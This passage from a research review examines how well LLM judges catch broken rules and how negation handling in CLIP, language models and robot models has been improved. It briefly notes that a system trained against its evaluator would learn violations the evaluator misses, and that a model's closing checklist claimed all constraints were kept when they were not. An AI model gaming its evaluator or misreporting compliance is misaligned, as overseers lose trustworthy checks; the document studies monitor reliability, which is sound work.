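A guard can do well on XSTest without understanding negation, because the main difficulty is usually a word with two meanings. Islam and colleagues quote the prompt "How can I not bomb the test at school?" A guard could ignore the "not" and still allow this prompt, as long as it knew that "bomb" can mean "fail". A better test would use the dangerous sense of a word both with and without a negation. Elkins and Chun suggest "Help me not hack this system" and "Help me hack this system", but did not test such pairs. None of the scores above are broken down by whether the prompt contains a negation.

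### Negative principles that work

Some evidence also favours negative wording. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, uses written principles to decide which of two responses a model should learn from. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 185 such principles on 1,800 conversations where they already knew the preferred response, either from people's choices or, in some cases, from a stated goal. An evaluator, Llama-3-8B, chose a response according to each principle.

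The evaluator's choices matched the favoured response more often when the principles were worded positively, with an odds ratio of 1.27. For example, if the match rate were 55% with negative wording, this odds ratio would put it at about 61% with positive wording.

The result was reversed after training. The researchers trained a model on 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution, then had Llama-3-8B compare its responses with the untrained version's under each principle. Eight of the ten principles with the best results were negatively worded, and eight of the ten with the worst results were positively worded. The model did well on avoiding aggression and poorly on putting humanity first. However, the worst result was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity.

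Neither comparison isolates the effect of wording. Kyrychenko and colleagues labelled existing principles as positive or negative instead of writing each one both ways. The negative principles often named specific things to avoid, while many of the positive ones concerned broad ideals such as human rights. The researchers suggest that models find specific principles easier to follow, which would explain the training results even if negative wording had no advantage.

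A principle about being cautious with medical advice shows how much the topic matters. It was among the worst of the 185 principles at predicting which response people favoured, but the trained model had its second-best result on it. People who ask a medical question may well prefer an answer that contains advice, even though a model can easily learn to withhold it. The negative wording evidently did not stop the model from learning the principle, and the poor match with people's preferences is not evidence that the evaluator misread it.

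## How often do language-model judges catch broken rules?

LLM judges catch nearly every deliberate violation, but far fewer of those a model commits while trying to follow the rule. In one study, they caught only 5 of the 30 research proposals in which people had found a violation. How well a model follows rules is a poor guide to how well it judges others, so researchers test judges directly on text with known violations.

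### Answers written to break a rule

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measures how well chatbots keep following a user's instructions over 50 turns. To choose a judge to mark the answers, the researchers first tested four candidates. They made 500 pairs of a task and a constraint, and had GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each write two answers to every pair, one meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. A judge then received one answer and one constraint, and could reason about them before giving a required "yes" or "no".

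| Judge | Violations caught | Compliant answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 98.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 98.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 98.8% | 11.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 98.6% | 8.9% |

The detection rates are very high, and all four judges are open models that a developer can run cheaply. But the violations were deliberate, which usually makes them easy to spot. A model deliberately breaking the rule "All responses must be snarky" will probably be polite throughout, while one that breaks it by accident may be polite in one paragraph out of six. The constraints also concern form and style, because the researchers left out rules about what an answer should cover.

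They had also removed constraints that judges tend to disagree about, keeping a constraint only if GLM-4.7, GPT-oss-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3 all gave the same verdict in at least 70% of trial cases. All three models appear in the table, and the test contains few rules that are hard for these judges to apply consistently.

The false-alarm rates may be too high, for a different reason. Some rules are harder to follow than to break, so an answer meant to comply may break the rule by accident. One constraint in the collection, for example, forbids any word longer than nine letters, which a writer could easily forget. A judge that rejected such an answer would be right, but the test would count a false alarm. The researchers checked only a subset of the answers by hand, so it is unclear how often this happened.

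### Violations by models that were trying to comply

In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), Lee, Koh and colleagues used violations that arose naturally. They took 141 instructions from two older benchmarks and divided them into 653 separate constraints. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, try to follow the instructions, because a stronger one would have made too few mistakes. People labelled 555 of the constraints as satisfied, 65 as violated and 33 as partly satisfied. Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instructions and agreed closely.

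One instruction is to write two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The model wrote, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." Both sentences are grammatical, but "near", "lone" and "tree" contain an "e". A judge that marks all three constraints as "satisfied" is right about two of them but misses the only violation.

The same thing happens across the whole benchmark. A program that always answers "satisfied" is right on 555 of 653 constraints, or 85.0%, and never catches anything. Lee, Koh and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so that the 65 violated constraints count as much as the 555 satisfied ones. The program's F1 is 0.92 for "satisfied" and 0 for the other two labels:

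(0.92 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.31

| Judge | Labels correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program that always answers "satisfied" | 85.0% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 85.3% | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 84.8% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.44 |

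The researchers tested seven models, some both with and without reasoning, for a total of 11 judges. Eight of the 11 got fewer labels right than the program. All 11 beat it easily on macro-F1, which also changes their ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first on that measure, although it gets fewer labels right than the tiny Qwen3.5-4B. It probably catches more of the real violations but also raises more false alarms, which greatly reduces its number of correct labels because the benchmark has so few violations.

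In a label-by-label analysis of representative judges, F1 was high for satisfied constraints, lower for violated ones and lowest for partly satisfied ones. Most judges called a partly satisfied constraint "satisfied" more often than "partly satisfied". This would matter a great deal for a prohibition, because a single breach is enough to break it. If a text must not contain the letter "e", a judge that gives credit for nearly keeping the rule will miss the violation when the letter occurs only once.

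Judges also gave inconsistent labels. When the researchers asked the same question five times, with some randomness in the output, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning gave more than one label on 5.2% of the constraints, GPT-5.2 with reasoning on 14.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%. Reasoning raised macro-F1 for every model tested with and without it, but it also raised the share of constraints on which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than one label from 2.9% to 14.1%.

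The results are much worse for Kruthof's research proposals. People checked 109 of them, 69 of which came from conversations where a user pressed the model to make the work more novel. With three ratings for each constraint, they found at least one violation in 30 proposals. The LLM judge reported a clear violation in 5 of those 30 and passed 77 of the other 79. Its miss rate was 83% and its false-alarm rate was about 3%, the reverse of the pattern in the test with deliberate violations. A second judging procedure took the constraints one by one. Of the 486 constraints that both this procedure and the people labelled, the people marked 27 as violated. The judge marked none as violated and called 21 of those 27 satisfied.

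Several things could explain so many misses. Violations in a research plan can be hard to find, since a plan that exceeds its budget can read much like one that doesn't. The judge, unlike the people, also received the model's closing checklist, which marked every constraint as kept. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged most of the proposals, is also lenient. It reported a clear violation in 4.3% of the proposals written under pressure, while GPT-5.4 reported one in 26.6% of the same set. A stricter judge would probably have caught more of the 30, but with more false alarms.

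The human labels are uncertain too. In one batch of 55 proposals, one rater marked 31 violations and another marked 86. Thirty proposals are also a small sample. Still, the measured detection rate was 5 out of 30, and the human labels would have to contain many errors for the true rate to be good.

### Service calls with planted violations

*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could find violations in customer-service calls. The agent has to follow a long guideline document, whose rules might include reading a request back to the caller or transferring anyone who asks for a person. The benchmark has 318 simulated dialogues from an airline, a health-care business and an insurer, with an average of 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. To plant a violation, the researchers altered a guideline before giving it to the simulated agent, and gave the judge the original.

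The researchers looked for alterations that were hard to detect. A language model proposed several, and they generated the agent's reply under each. They kept an alteration only if one judge confirmed that the agent's behaviour had changed and another judge, applying the original guideline, failed to report a violation.

For each of the agent's turns, the judge under test had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had violated it. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three businesses.

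| Judge | Violating turns flagged | Conversations judged wholly correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87–89% | 39–51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 26–32% | 1–2% |

The scores in the second column look alarming partly because the measure is very strict. A conversation counts only if the judge names the right guideline and gives the right verdict at every turn. A judge that was right on 92% of turns, with independent errors, would get every turn of a 16-turn conversation right only about 26% of the time (0.92^16). Some errors also wouldn't matter to a developer who only wants to know whether the agent broke a rule. In one example, GPT-5 correctly decided that a polite goodbye broke no rule but cited the guideline on transferring calls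 instead of the one on ending them.

Detection rates are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates. GPT-5 gave both the right guideline and the right verdict on about 92% of compliant turns, so its false-alarm rate is at most about 8%. The researchers also tested nine reward models, which developers normally use to score chatbots' answers during training. One flagged 96% of violating turns in health care, more than any judge in the table, but it also flagged 86% of the compliant ones.

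Yang and colleagues classified the causes of 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed. In 180 cases, it had matched the turn to the wrong guideline or the wrong step of a procedure. In 41, it had accepted behaviour that resembled what the guideline required, and in 33 it had overlooked evidence in the conversation. Only one miss was attributed to misunderstanding what the conversation or the guideline meant, as were 12 of the 208 errors on compliant turns. In long service calls, then, GPT-5 had much more trouble working out which rule applied than understanding the rule. However, the classification has no category for negation, so a misread "not" could have been counted under another cause.

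Some of the labels are debatable. Under one guideline, a caller who reports a damaged mobility aid and wants compensation must go to "a human agent or claims workflow". The agent started taking down the claim itself, and GPT-5 treated this as a claims workflow. The benchmark counts that as a missed violation, but many people would probably agree with GPT-5.

The selection method makes such cases more likely because it keeps alterations in which a judge found no violation, and that judge will sometimes have been right. A human expert reviewed 100 candidate cases and agreed with this judge on 84. Yang and colleagues do not say how many of those 84 they kept and labelled as violations. GPT-5's true detection rate could therefore be somewhat higher than 78% to 84%.

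The most encouraging result came from the trained judge. The researchers took Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had caught less than a third of the violations, and trained it on 1,400 examples from the airline calls. GPT-5, given the correct labels, wrote the reasoning for the model to imitate. The small model then outperformed GPT-5 in both columns for all three businesses, including the two not in its training data. Gemini 3 Pro still caught more violations than the trained model.

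However, the same procedure produced the violations for both training and testing, so the trained model may have learned what an altered guideline looks like, which would not help it catch a real agent's mistakes. Testing it on Kruthof's 109 proposals, or on real calls labelled by people, would show how much of the gain generalizes.

### Why the results differ so much

These benchmarks differ in how obvious the violations are, how long the record is and how the researchers chose the cases. No study has changed one of these while keeping the others fixed, so it is hard to say how much each affects the share of violations that judges catch.

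The choice of cases can change a detection rate drastically. Suppose a judge catches 99% of some kind of violation, and researchers build a test from the 1% it misses. That judge will do terribly on the test, and a similar judge will probably do badly too. GPT-5's detection rate of about 80% was measured on violations of a kind that another judge had missed, so its rate for ordinary mistakes in service calls could be much higher. By contrast, Canaverde and colleagues removed the constraints on which judges disagreed, so judges would probably do worse on an unfiltered set of rules than on theirs.

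The length of the record matters because a judge may have to combine evidence from many places. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares three judges with people on 200 examples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had kept its working environment intact, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which meant tracking everything it did through long logs. Irrelevant material may cause part of the difficulty, since Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that judges given only the most relevant 11% of a source text still caught nearly as many errors.

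Answer length can't fully explain why judges miss broken rules. The answer about the pond and the fox is 13 words long, and many others in that benchmark are also short, yet the judges still handled violated constraints less well than satisfied ones. The obviousness of the violation probably matters more there. An English answer breaks a rule to write in Dutch in every sentence, while a single forbidden "e" is easy to overlook.

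Tests with natural violations are the most relevant to developers, because few systems break rules on purpose. A system that has learned to get past its evaluator is an exception. Its violations would be more like the planted ones, since training would have selected for violations that the evaluator missed.

### When violations are rare

Half of the answers in the test by Canaverde and colleagues broke a rule. In normal use, violations may be far rarer, and this changes how many of a judge's alerts are real. Let *p* be the share of outputs that break the rule, *d* the share of violations that the judge catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real is

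p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

GPT-oss-120B caught 98.8% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.5% of the outputs that kept the rule. If 10 of 1,000 outputs broke a rule, a judge with these rates would catch about 10 violations (10 × 0.988) and wrongly flag about 114 other outputs (990 × 0.115). Only 8% of its 124 alerts would be correct. In the original test, where half the outputs broke a rule, the same rates would make 90% of the alerts correct.

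The next table repeats the calculation with the rates of two other judges. The last row is a rough estimate because its rates come from only 109 proposals.

| Source of the rates | Violations caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B, deliberate violations | 9.9 | 114 | 8% |
| GLM-4.7, deliberate violations | 9.9 | 88 | 10% |
| Judge of Kruthof's proposals | 1.7 | 25 | 6% |

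A lower false-alarm rate does not necessarily make a judge's alerts more reliable. The judge in the last row raises far fewer false alarms, but it catches so few violations that an even smaller share of its alerts is correct.

Whether 114 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged outputs. If the judge blocks them all, users lose more than a tenth of their legitimate results. If a person reviews them, that person has 124 outputs to check instead of 1,000, and the judge misses almost no broken rules. The reviewer will still find nothing wrong in 11 cases out of 12 and may stop looking carefully, as did the testers who approved one harmless command after another. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%.

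A second, slower check of the flagged outputs could remove many of the false alarms, though Anthropic's two-stage classifier also let more real violations through. Some of the 11.5% may be correct rejections of answers that broke the rule, which would make the true number of false alarms lower.

The rarity of violations matters less if the judge provides the reward in training. The factor J from the first section, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, then matters most, and it does not depend on *p*. J is 0.87 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.14 for the judge of the research proposals. A system would learn very slowly from the second judge even if that judge's errors were random. They probably aren't, since the judge seems to miss the less obvious violations.

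### Are prohibitions harder to enforce than requirements?

None of these benchmarks reports separate results for prohibitions and requirements. That is the most important missing measurement for deciding whether to trust an LLM judge with a "do not" rule.

The published examples suggest that the tests contain mostly requirements. Canaverde and colleagues print 50 of their constraints, and only about four forbid anything, among them "Don't use any pronouns" and "Don't use the word 'and'". They dropped constraints that models usually satisfied without being told to, which may have removed many other prohibitions. Models usually obey most of the prohibitions that developers care about, such as not insulting the customer, without being told. The eight guidelines that Yang and colleagues print with their examples of errors all require the agent to do something. Lee, Koh and colleagues sort their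 constraints into eight types, including length, format and tone, but these types don't separate prohibitions from requirements. The rule about the letter "e" and a rule requiring some keyword would both come under vocabulary.

Two other datasets label prohibitions, but the labels were not used to test the judge. An LLM classified 25 of Kruthof's 234 constraints as prohibitions. According to an LLM judge, models broke prohibitions less often than any other type of constraint, but the judge could have produced the same result by missing broken prohibitions more often than broken requirements. Each brief also had a list of banned moves, which the human raters could read but did not grade.

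*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 constraints for business writing, including "Avoid given keywords" and "Use given keywords". A program checks both of those, so they provide no evidence about judges. GPT-4o-mini judges the constraints that depend on meaning, including one against contradictions and one against unsupported superlatives. On 250 responses, its agreement with two people was 0.82 and 0.83, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.94. The paper gives these figures only for all the judged constraints together.

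The judge found that all seven models avoided contradictions at least 99% of the time, but avoided unsupported superlatives only 66% to 79% of the time. The result for contradictions could mean that modern models rarely contradict themselves in a short marketing email, or that the judge couldn't detect it when they did. The figures for superlatives do show that the judge reports some kinds of broken prohibitions.

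Sorting the existing constraints into prohibitions and requirements would be an easy first step, but the samples are small. *MCJudgeBench* has only 65 violated constraints. If a quarter of them were prohibitions, the miss rate for prohibitions would be based on about 16 cases, with a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points either way. The test with deliberate violations has more cases, but the judges caught so many of them that a difference between prohibitions and requirements would be hard to detect.

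Sorting would also mix the effect of a rule's wording with the effect of the evidence that it was broken. Catching a broken requirement often means noticing that something is missing, whereas a broken prohibition leaves something to find, such as a forbidden word. A judge might do better on prohibitions for that reason alone, even if it sometimes misread "not".

A better test would state each rule both ways, as Han and Kim did with their counselling requirements, and apply both versions to natural violations that people had labelled. Researchers could then measure the miss rate and false-alarm rate for each version, and any difference between the two versions would come from the wording, not from the kind of evidence.

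## How far does retraining or adjusting the model fix negation?

Researchers have greatly raised models' scores on negation tests, usually with little harm to their handling of affirmative sentences. These gains may not mean that the models have learned negation in general, because most studies test a fix on the same kinds of sentences they used for training. None of the studies below tested a fix in an evaluator that has to notice broken rules.

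### Training on millions of negated captions

Negated captions are rare on the internet, so an obvious remedy is to write more of them. Alhamoud and colleagues started from CC12M, which has about 10 million captioned pictures. For each picture, the language model LLaMA 3.1 listed objects that the caption mentioned and others that would fit the scene but were missing, and an object detector checked both lists. LLaMA then wrote new captions that said the missing objects were absent. One set has three such captions per picture, about 30 million in all. The other is multiple-choice, with one correct caption and three hard negatives per picture, about 40 million in all.

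They trained CLIP on the first set with its usual contrastive loss. For the second set they added a loss that compares only the four captions written for the same picture:

−log [ exp s(correct caption) / Σ exp s(each of the four captions) ]

Here s is the caption's similarity to the picture. The wrong captions mention much the same objects as the right one, so matching nouns is not enough to reduce this loss. The total loss is

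α × contrastive loss + (1 − α) × multiple-choice loss

After training on the first set alone, CLIP's recall@5 on negated COCO captions rose from 48.0% to 57.8%. But training on CC12M's original captions raised it to 54.5%, so about two thirds of the gain came from additional ordinary training. Training on the negated captions also cut the gap between ordinary and negated searches from 6.8 points to 0.7. However, a model could also close this gap by ignoring phrases like "there is no fork", and CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy did not improve.

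Adding the second set raised multiple-choice accuracy but could make ordinary searches worse. With α at 0.99, CLIP got 46.9% of the COCO questions right, and its recall on ordinary captions was 54.2%, about the same as before any training. With α at 0, it got 61.0% right, but its recall on ordinary captions fell to 33.9%. On videos, even the 0.99 mixture lowered recall, from 50.6% to 46.9% on ordinary captions and from 45.8% to 43.9% on negated ones.

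### Is the gain 28% or 40%?

The abstract of the paper's first version reports a 40% boost in multiple-choice accuracy, and a later version reports 28%. The 40% figure comes from NegCLIP, which rose from 10.2% to 51.0% on COCO. Plain CLIP rose by 30.6 points in the same version. But that version's scores for models before retraining were probably too low, including the 15% it gave for CLIP, which would inflate the gains.

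Le, Durrant and colleagues (2026) measured the models again in *HANCLIP*. NegCLIP gained about 30 points, close to the figure in the later abstract, and plain CLIP gained about 16. Their table also includes their own method, which trains CLIP on only 20,000 examples.

| Model | Correct answer is affirmative | Correct answer is hybrid | Correct answer is only a negation | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
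| CLIP | 69.2% | 39.5% | 6.9% | 39.4% |
| CLIP, trained on NegBench's captions | 73.0% | 56.4% | 34.1% | 55.0% |
| NegCLIP | 47.2% | 16.4% | 14.8% | 26.5% |
| NegCLIP, trained on NegBench's captions | 80.2% | 60.1% | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| CLIP, trained with HANCLIP | 62.4% | 43.4% | 10.9% | 39.6% |

The fourth column matters most for a rule such as "no people in the zone". Before training, the models chose the wrong caption almost every time. After training on some 70 million captions, they score only 3 to 9 points above guessing. Much of the overall gain comes from questions whose correct answer also names something in the picture. Affirmative accuracy rose too. HANCLIP takes far fewer resources to train, but it barely improved plain CLIP on negations and made it worse on affirmative questions.

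These questions also favour the trained model, because both the training captions and the test captions were written with LLaMA and describe present and absent objects. Sammani and colleagues used other measures and found smaller gains. On their short search queries, the trained CLIP's top picture was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 44.9% for ordinary CLIP. On NegBench's own captions, about 12% of the trained model's otherwise suitable top pictures still contained the excluded object, compared with about 15% before training.

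NegationCLIP, from *Know "No" Better* (2025), uses far less data, about 229,000 pairs. It retrains only the part of CLIP that processes text, which helps keep the model compatible with systems already built on it. The paper found no loss of general ability in tests of image classification and ordinary searches.

*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared NegationCLIP with CLIP trained on NegBench's captions. NegationCLIP answered 35.9% of the multiple-choice COCO questions correctly, and the other model 54.4%. But NegationCLIP did better on COCO-Confusion, which tests image search. In the search "a car is present but no traffic light", for example, every picture shows a car and some also show a traffic light. NegationCLIP scored 72.9 and the other model 68.8, where 100 means ranking every correct picture above every wrong one. Training on NegBench's captions may therefore have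 partly taught CLIP the multiple-choice format.

Cost is a smaller problem, and *TNG-CLIP* (2025) reduces it by generating negated captions during training instead of preparing a huge fixed set.

### Why more captions may not be enough

*From No to Know* (2025), a survey, warns that adding negated examples does not necessarily improve comprehension, because models often rely on superficial cues. Kim and colleagues go further and argue that a model that represents a caption as a single vector can at best ignore an unwanted object and can't penalize a picture for containing it.

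Suppose that a picture's vector records how strongly it shows each concept, with a value *a* that is never below zero. The caption's vector gives each concept a weight *b*, and the similarity score is the sum of all the products *a* × *b*. Take two pictures of a cat that differ only in that one also has a dog. For the caption "a cat without a dog",

score(cat only) − score(cat and dog) = −a(dog) × b(dog)

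The correct picture scores higher only if b(dog) is negative. Contrastive training pulls the caption's vector towards pictures that match it. None of those pictures contains a dog, so they pull b(dog) towards zero but not below it. At zero, a dog in the picture has no effect on the score. Kim and colleagues call this dilution, as opposed to rejection. Dilution would be useless for enforcing "no people in the zone", because the score would be the same whether or not anyone was there.

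The proof covers only the part of contrastive training that pulls captions towards matching pictures. Training also pushes captions away from the other pictures in the batch, and some of those may show a cat with a dog. Kim and colleagues address this less formally. They argue that the model tends to learn one general response to "without", as ConCLIP did, because the word appears in every such caption while any particular unwanted object appears in few of them. This plausibly explains why training has worked poorly, but it does not prove that no amount of training could work.

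Changing the training objective can help. In *Bi-MCQ*, Kim and Lee (2026) point out that most chest X-rays show no sign of most diseases, so a model learns little from a statement such as "There is no pneumonia", which matches nearly every image. They replaced contrastive training with multiple-choice questions in which the model picks either the right statement for an X-ray or the right X-ray for a statement.

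They measured how well a statement's scores separate X-rays that fit it from those that don't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For negative statements, the CARZero model's score rose from 0.429 to 0.836 on the collection they had used for training, and from 0.491 to 0.896 on another collection, CheXpert. Its score for affirmative statements on CheXpert fell slightly, from 0.923 to 0.896. The gain did not always transfer to other collections. On PadChest, a second model, MedKLIP, stayed at about chance, with 0.480 before and 0.490 after.

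Compared with contrastive training, the new method narrowed the gap between affirmative and negative statements by an average of 0.12, so the gains don't come from extra training alone. Kim and Lee also changed how the models combine images and text, which may account for part of the difference. All their negative test statements had the form "There is no [disease]", so the results don't show whether the models could understand wordings such as "the lungs are clear".

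### Adjusting CLIP without retraining it

CLIP's text network already registers that a caption is negated, and Sammani and colleagues tried to make that information count. Their classifier had learned a direction, *w*, that separates negated captions from ordinary ones. At every layer they moved the caption's internal vector, *h*, part of the way in that direction while roughly preserving its length:

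new h = (1 − k)h + k|h|w

The constant *k* sets the size of the shift. On the short queries, the shift raised the share of correct top pictures from 44.9% to 54.3%, about the same result as training on NegBench's captions. The method needed only 4,000 captions with their negations, and no pictures. The queries were written separately from those captions, so the method transfers to some new wordings. The shift applies only to negated queries, so affirmative ones should be unaffected, but this requires detecting the negation first.

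In *Seeing what's not there* (2026), Aggarwal, More and colleagues use a different adjustment, which Kim and colleagues describe as finding the unwanted concept and removing its direction from the caption's vector. Without training, this method got 70.0% of NegBench's COCO questions right, compared with 54.4% for CLIP trained on millions of negated captions. By Kim and colleagues' argument, however, it still only ignores the unwanted object.

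Their own method, Know-Thy-Not, adds a penalty based on the picture. For the query "a cat without a dog", it works as follows:

1. A grammar program looks for cues such as "no", "without" and "free of", and splits the query into a wanted object (cat) and an unwanted one (dog).
2. The method removes the "dog" direction from the query's vector and measures the similarity between what is left and the picture.
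3. It measures the picture's similarity to "cat" and to "dog" separately. The similarity to "cat" serves as the threshold, because some pictures have high similarity to everything.
4. It calculates a penalty that rises steeply once the similarity to "dog" exceeds the threshold, and subtracts it from the score in step 2.

With one wanted object, the penalty simplifies to

p = σ(50 × [s(dog) − s(cat)]) − 0.25

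where s is similarity and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the similarity to "dog" is 0.04 higher than to "cat", p is 0.63. If it is 0.04 lower, p is −0.13, which slightly raises the picture's score.

Know-Thy-Not answered 79.5% of the COCO questions correctly and scored 82.8 on COCO-Confusion, where only removing the direction scored 73.2. Recall on ordinary captions barely changed, from 65.3% to 65.2%. Know-Thy-Not improved COCO-Confusion results for all nine models that Kim and colleagues tried, including recent versions of SigLIP 2.

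The grammar program handles the negation, and CLIP only has to recognise objects. The program could easily miss the negation in a new wording such as "keep people out of the zone". The threshold is also awkward for prohibitions, because it comes from the wanted objects and a bare rule such as "no people" names no wanted objects. The method also penalises an object's presence, so under "do not touch the knife" it would penalise every frame that shows a knife.

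Another approach adjusts the model while it is in use. In *Negation-Aware Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to split each caption into wanted and unwanted parts and write a reversed version that swaps them. They then adjust the text network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values, to move each caption closer to the pictures it probably describes and further from its reversed version. The method needs no labels, changes less than 0.014% of the parameters and roughly matches or beats the best retrained CLIP models. But it learns partly by comparing different captions in a batch, and an evaluator may apply the same rule to every frame, leaving no different captions to compare. The verdict on a frame could also depend on what the model processed earlier, which would make verdicts hard to reproduce.

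### Larger corrections for confident answers

Yoon and colleagues designed their training method around the failure they had found in language models, in which the "not" moves the model away from its original answer but not far enough. The method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training or ALiT, exaggerates the shift that the model already makes. It works with logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next word before converting them to probabilities. A frozen copy of the model provides the logits for the original question and for the negated one, and the training target is

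target = original + β × (negated − original)

When β is 1, the target matches what the model already does. The method chooses the smallest β of at least 1 at which another answer beats the original by a margin of α × *m*, where *m* is the original answer's lead over the runner-up on the question without "not". A more confident answer has a larger *m*, so it needs a larger correction, both because there is a bigger lead to overturn and because the alternative has to win by more.

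If "Paris" is the runner-up to "Madrid" and *d* is again the shift towards "Paris" that the "not" causes, then, as long as the result is at least 1,

β = (1 + α)m / d

If α is 0.5 and *d* is 8, a lead of 6 requires a β of about 1.1, and a lead of 10 requires about 1.9. The loss penalises the model for departing from this target on the negated question, and a second term penalises it for changing its answers to ordinary questions. The target does not specify "Paris" as the correct answer, so the model does not have to learn a particular alternative.

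Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from PopQA and tested it on their five other sources. They compared ALiT with three other methods: ordinary fine-tuning on example answers; unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers; and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Variety in the table is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each kind of question. General ability is the average score on four standard benchmarks.

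| Training | Changed its answer | Changed answer of the right kind | Variety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

Only ALiT greatly reduced repetition while avoiding two problems the other methods caused, though it ranks last of the four methods in the first column. Unlikelihood training and DPO often made the model give the wrong kind of answer, and ordinary fine-tuning taught it to rely on a few stock answers. On PopQA itself, the most common answer made up about 92% of the fine-tuned model's answers to each kind of question.

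Ordinary fine-tuning apparently made performance worse in cases where the negation rules out the stock answer, lowering the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%. In the same comparison, ALiT reached 40.2% in these cases and 67.1% in the rest. These figures are uncertain because ALiT's two results are hard to reconcile with its overall 85.0%.

ALiT transfers well to new subjects, including questions about pictures, and did not change accuracy on the original questions. But the training and test questions used the same four forms of negation: "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The method also rewards the model for changing its answer whenever a question is negated. Many negations in an evaluator's prompt should not change the verdict, such as one in a remark that the agent did not finish the task. ALiT might teach the model to reverse its answer whenever "not" appears, as DeBERTa's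 training apparently did.

Tan and Blanco report gains on tasks closer to an evaluator's work. They gave models extra pre-training focused on negation cues, and results improved on five benchmarks covering question answering, information retrieval and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the models were small.

### Robots and excluded objects

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *TELL ROBOT WHAT NOT TO DO*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on NegaBench, a set of ten simulated scenarios with instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". An attempt succeeds only if the robot finishes the task and respects the exclusion.

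One of the models, π0.5, succeeded in 92.77% of attempts with affirmative instructions and 2.60% with negated ones. On a real robot, the figures were 91.6% and 12.4%. When told to put a bowl in the microwave "except the stainless-steel bowl", it failed all 50 times. Choosing at random between the steel bowl and the ceramic one would have worked much more often, so the model evidently tended to pick the object the instruction named.

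Li and colleagues then tested how the instruction affects the robot's movements. The robot could still respond differently to different instructions when they stopped the part of the model that generates movements from using the words directly, but not when they stopped the words from influencing the model's representation of the image. A fix therefore has to change how the instruction affects what the model picks out in the image.

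Their method, NegaAlign, freezes the whole model and inserts small trainable layers into the part that processes images and language. Each inserted layer separates the instruction's content from its polarity and calculates a gate, *g*, between 0 and 1:

new representation = old representation + g × correction

Training pushes *g* towards 0 for affirmative instructions, which leaves them nearly unchanged, and towards 1 for negated ones. It also pushes the corrected content towards the content of an affirmative instruction that satisfies the exclusion, such as "place the hamburger on the plate".

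The training signal for the image comes from a "teacher", the same frozen model without the inserted layers. The teacher processes one image twice, once with the hamburger instruction and once with the excluded instruction (to place the chips). The places where its two representations differ most usually show the relevant objects. The model with the inserted layers then processes the same image with the negated instruction, and training makes its representation at those places match the teacher's hamburger version. The method needs no recordings of robots following negated instructions.

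| Version of π0.5 | Success, affirmative | Success, negated |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative demonstrations only | 92.77% | 2.60% |
| Small vision-language model rewrites the instruction | 71.58% | 55.70% |
| Demonstrations of negated instructions added | 91.41% | 88.60% |
| NegaAlign | 92.51% | 88.45% |

NegaAlign did nearly as well as training on real examples of the negated tasks, and took 4.6 hours to train instead of 180. Both the teacher's image signal and the gated layers matter. Without the image signal, success on negated instructions was 21.35%. When Li and colleagues replaced the gated layers with ungated ones, success on affirmative instructions fell to 40.52%. The other two models gained less, reaching 57.75% and 63.30% on negated instructions.

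On the real robot, success with negated instructions rose from 12.4% to 88.8%, while success with affirmative ones was 90.8%. The robot still handed over the knife when asked for it, so it had not simply learned to avoid knives. Its weakest result was on "Hand me a piece of tableware, but not the knife", where it succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts. The 13 failures could include attempts where it chose an allowed item but failed to deliver it, as well as those where it handed over the knife.

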